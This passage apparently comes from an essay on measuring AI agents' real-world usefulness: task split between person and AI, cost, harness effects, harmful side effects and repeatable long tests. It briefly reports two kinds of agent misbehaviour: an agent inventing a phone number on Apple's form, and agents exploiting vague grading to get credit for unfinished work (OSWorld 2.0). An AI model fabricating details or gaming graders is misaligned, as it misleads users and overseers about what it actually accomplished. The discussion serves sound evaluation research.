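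The comparison also depends on which tasks the person does and which the AI does. If the data scientist spent 40 minutes clarifying each question herself, System A would get 81 of 100 projects right, and its cost would fall to about $354, the same as System B's. *READY or Not* (2026) includes this kind of choice in its evaluation by comparing rules for when a person should review the AI's work and looking for the cheapest one that meets a reliability target.

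The software around a model also affects its score. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.9% with Anthropic's own agent software and 30.6% with another program, so the report should name the whole setup.

The example assumes that the data scientist catches every failure. A real report should also count the errors she missed and any harm they caused. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which tests office tasks, reports harmful side effects, such as an email sent to the wrong person, alongside success and cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 both completed about 88% of the tasks. Claude had harmful side effects on 8.8% of them and cost 10.5 cents a task, compared with 6.8% and 2.2 cents for Kimi.

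### Why simple scores persist

The employer's test would take 450 hours of the data scientist's time, or about 11 weeks, not counting time to redo failed projects. Developers might release better systems before she finished. The employer could use ten projects per system instead, but System A would then do at least as well as System B about 18% of the time by chance. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) distinguishes what AI can achieve from what a firm has enough evidence to hand over safely. Getting that evidence can cost so much that a firm sensibly leaves useful AI unused.

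Realistic tests are also hard to repeat. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to make a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The single run cost about $1,000, including $975 for checking whether Apple had replied. By comparison, Li and colleagues ran their most expensive system on 65 tasks for $210, and grading the results with an AI judge cost about $2.

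The app test revealed problems that a pass-or-fail score would have hidden. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, and the app had a sound switch that did nothing. But the result also depended on judgment. People stepped in five times, and Kapoor and colleagues blamed the agent for only one of those interventions, when it forgot where to find its login details. They attributed a software crash to the surrounding system, but acknowledge that others might disagree. A later agent could also read about the test online, which would make its result hard to compare with the first. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend such tests for discovering what AI can do, rather than for ranking systems.

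Making a long test repeatable is difficult even in a controlled setting. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, found that small errors can build up over many steps and that capable agents can exploit vague grading to earn credit for unfinished work. Precise grading makes cheating harder, but it also favors the tidy tasks that already dominate benchmarks.

As a compromise, *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers use cheap tests of AI alone to screen systems, simulated users to improve how the AI works with people, and real participants mainly to test systems close to release. Simulated users are an imperfect substitute because they may not get tired or misunderstand things the way people do.

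Full-project tests could also make simpler tests more useful. If the employer in the example tested a few systems on full projects, she could check whether a simpler measure, such as a system's lowest score on any essential task, predicted success. She could then use that measure to screen new systems. She would still have to repeat the full test occasionally, because a measure that worked for older systems can fail on newer ones, as the Center for AI Safety found with its AI judge.
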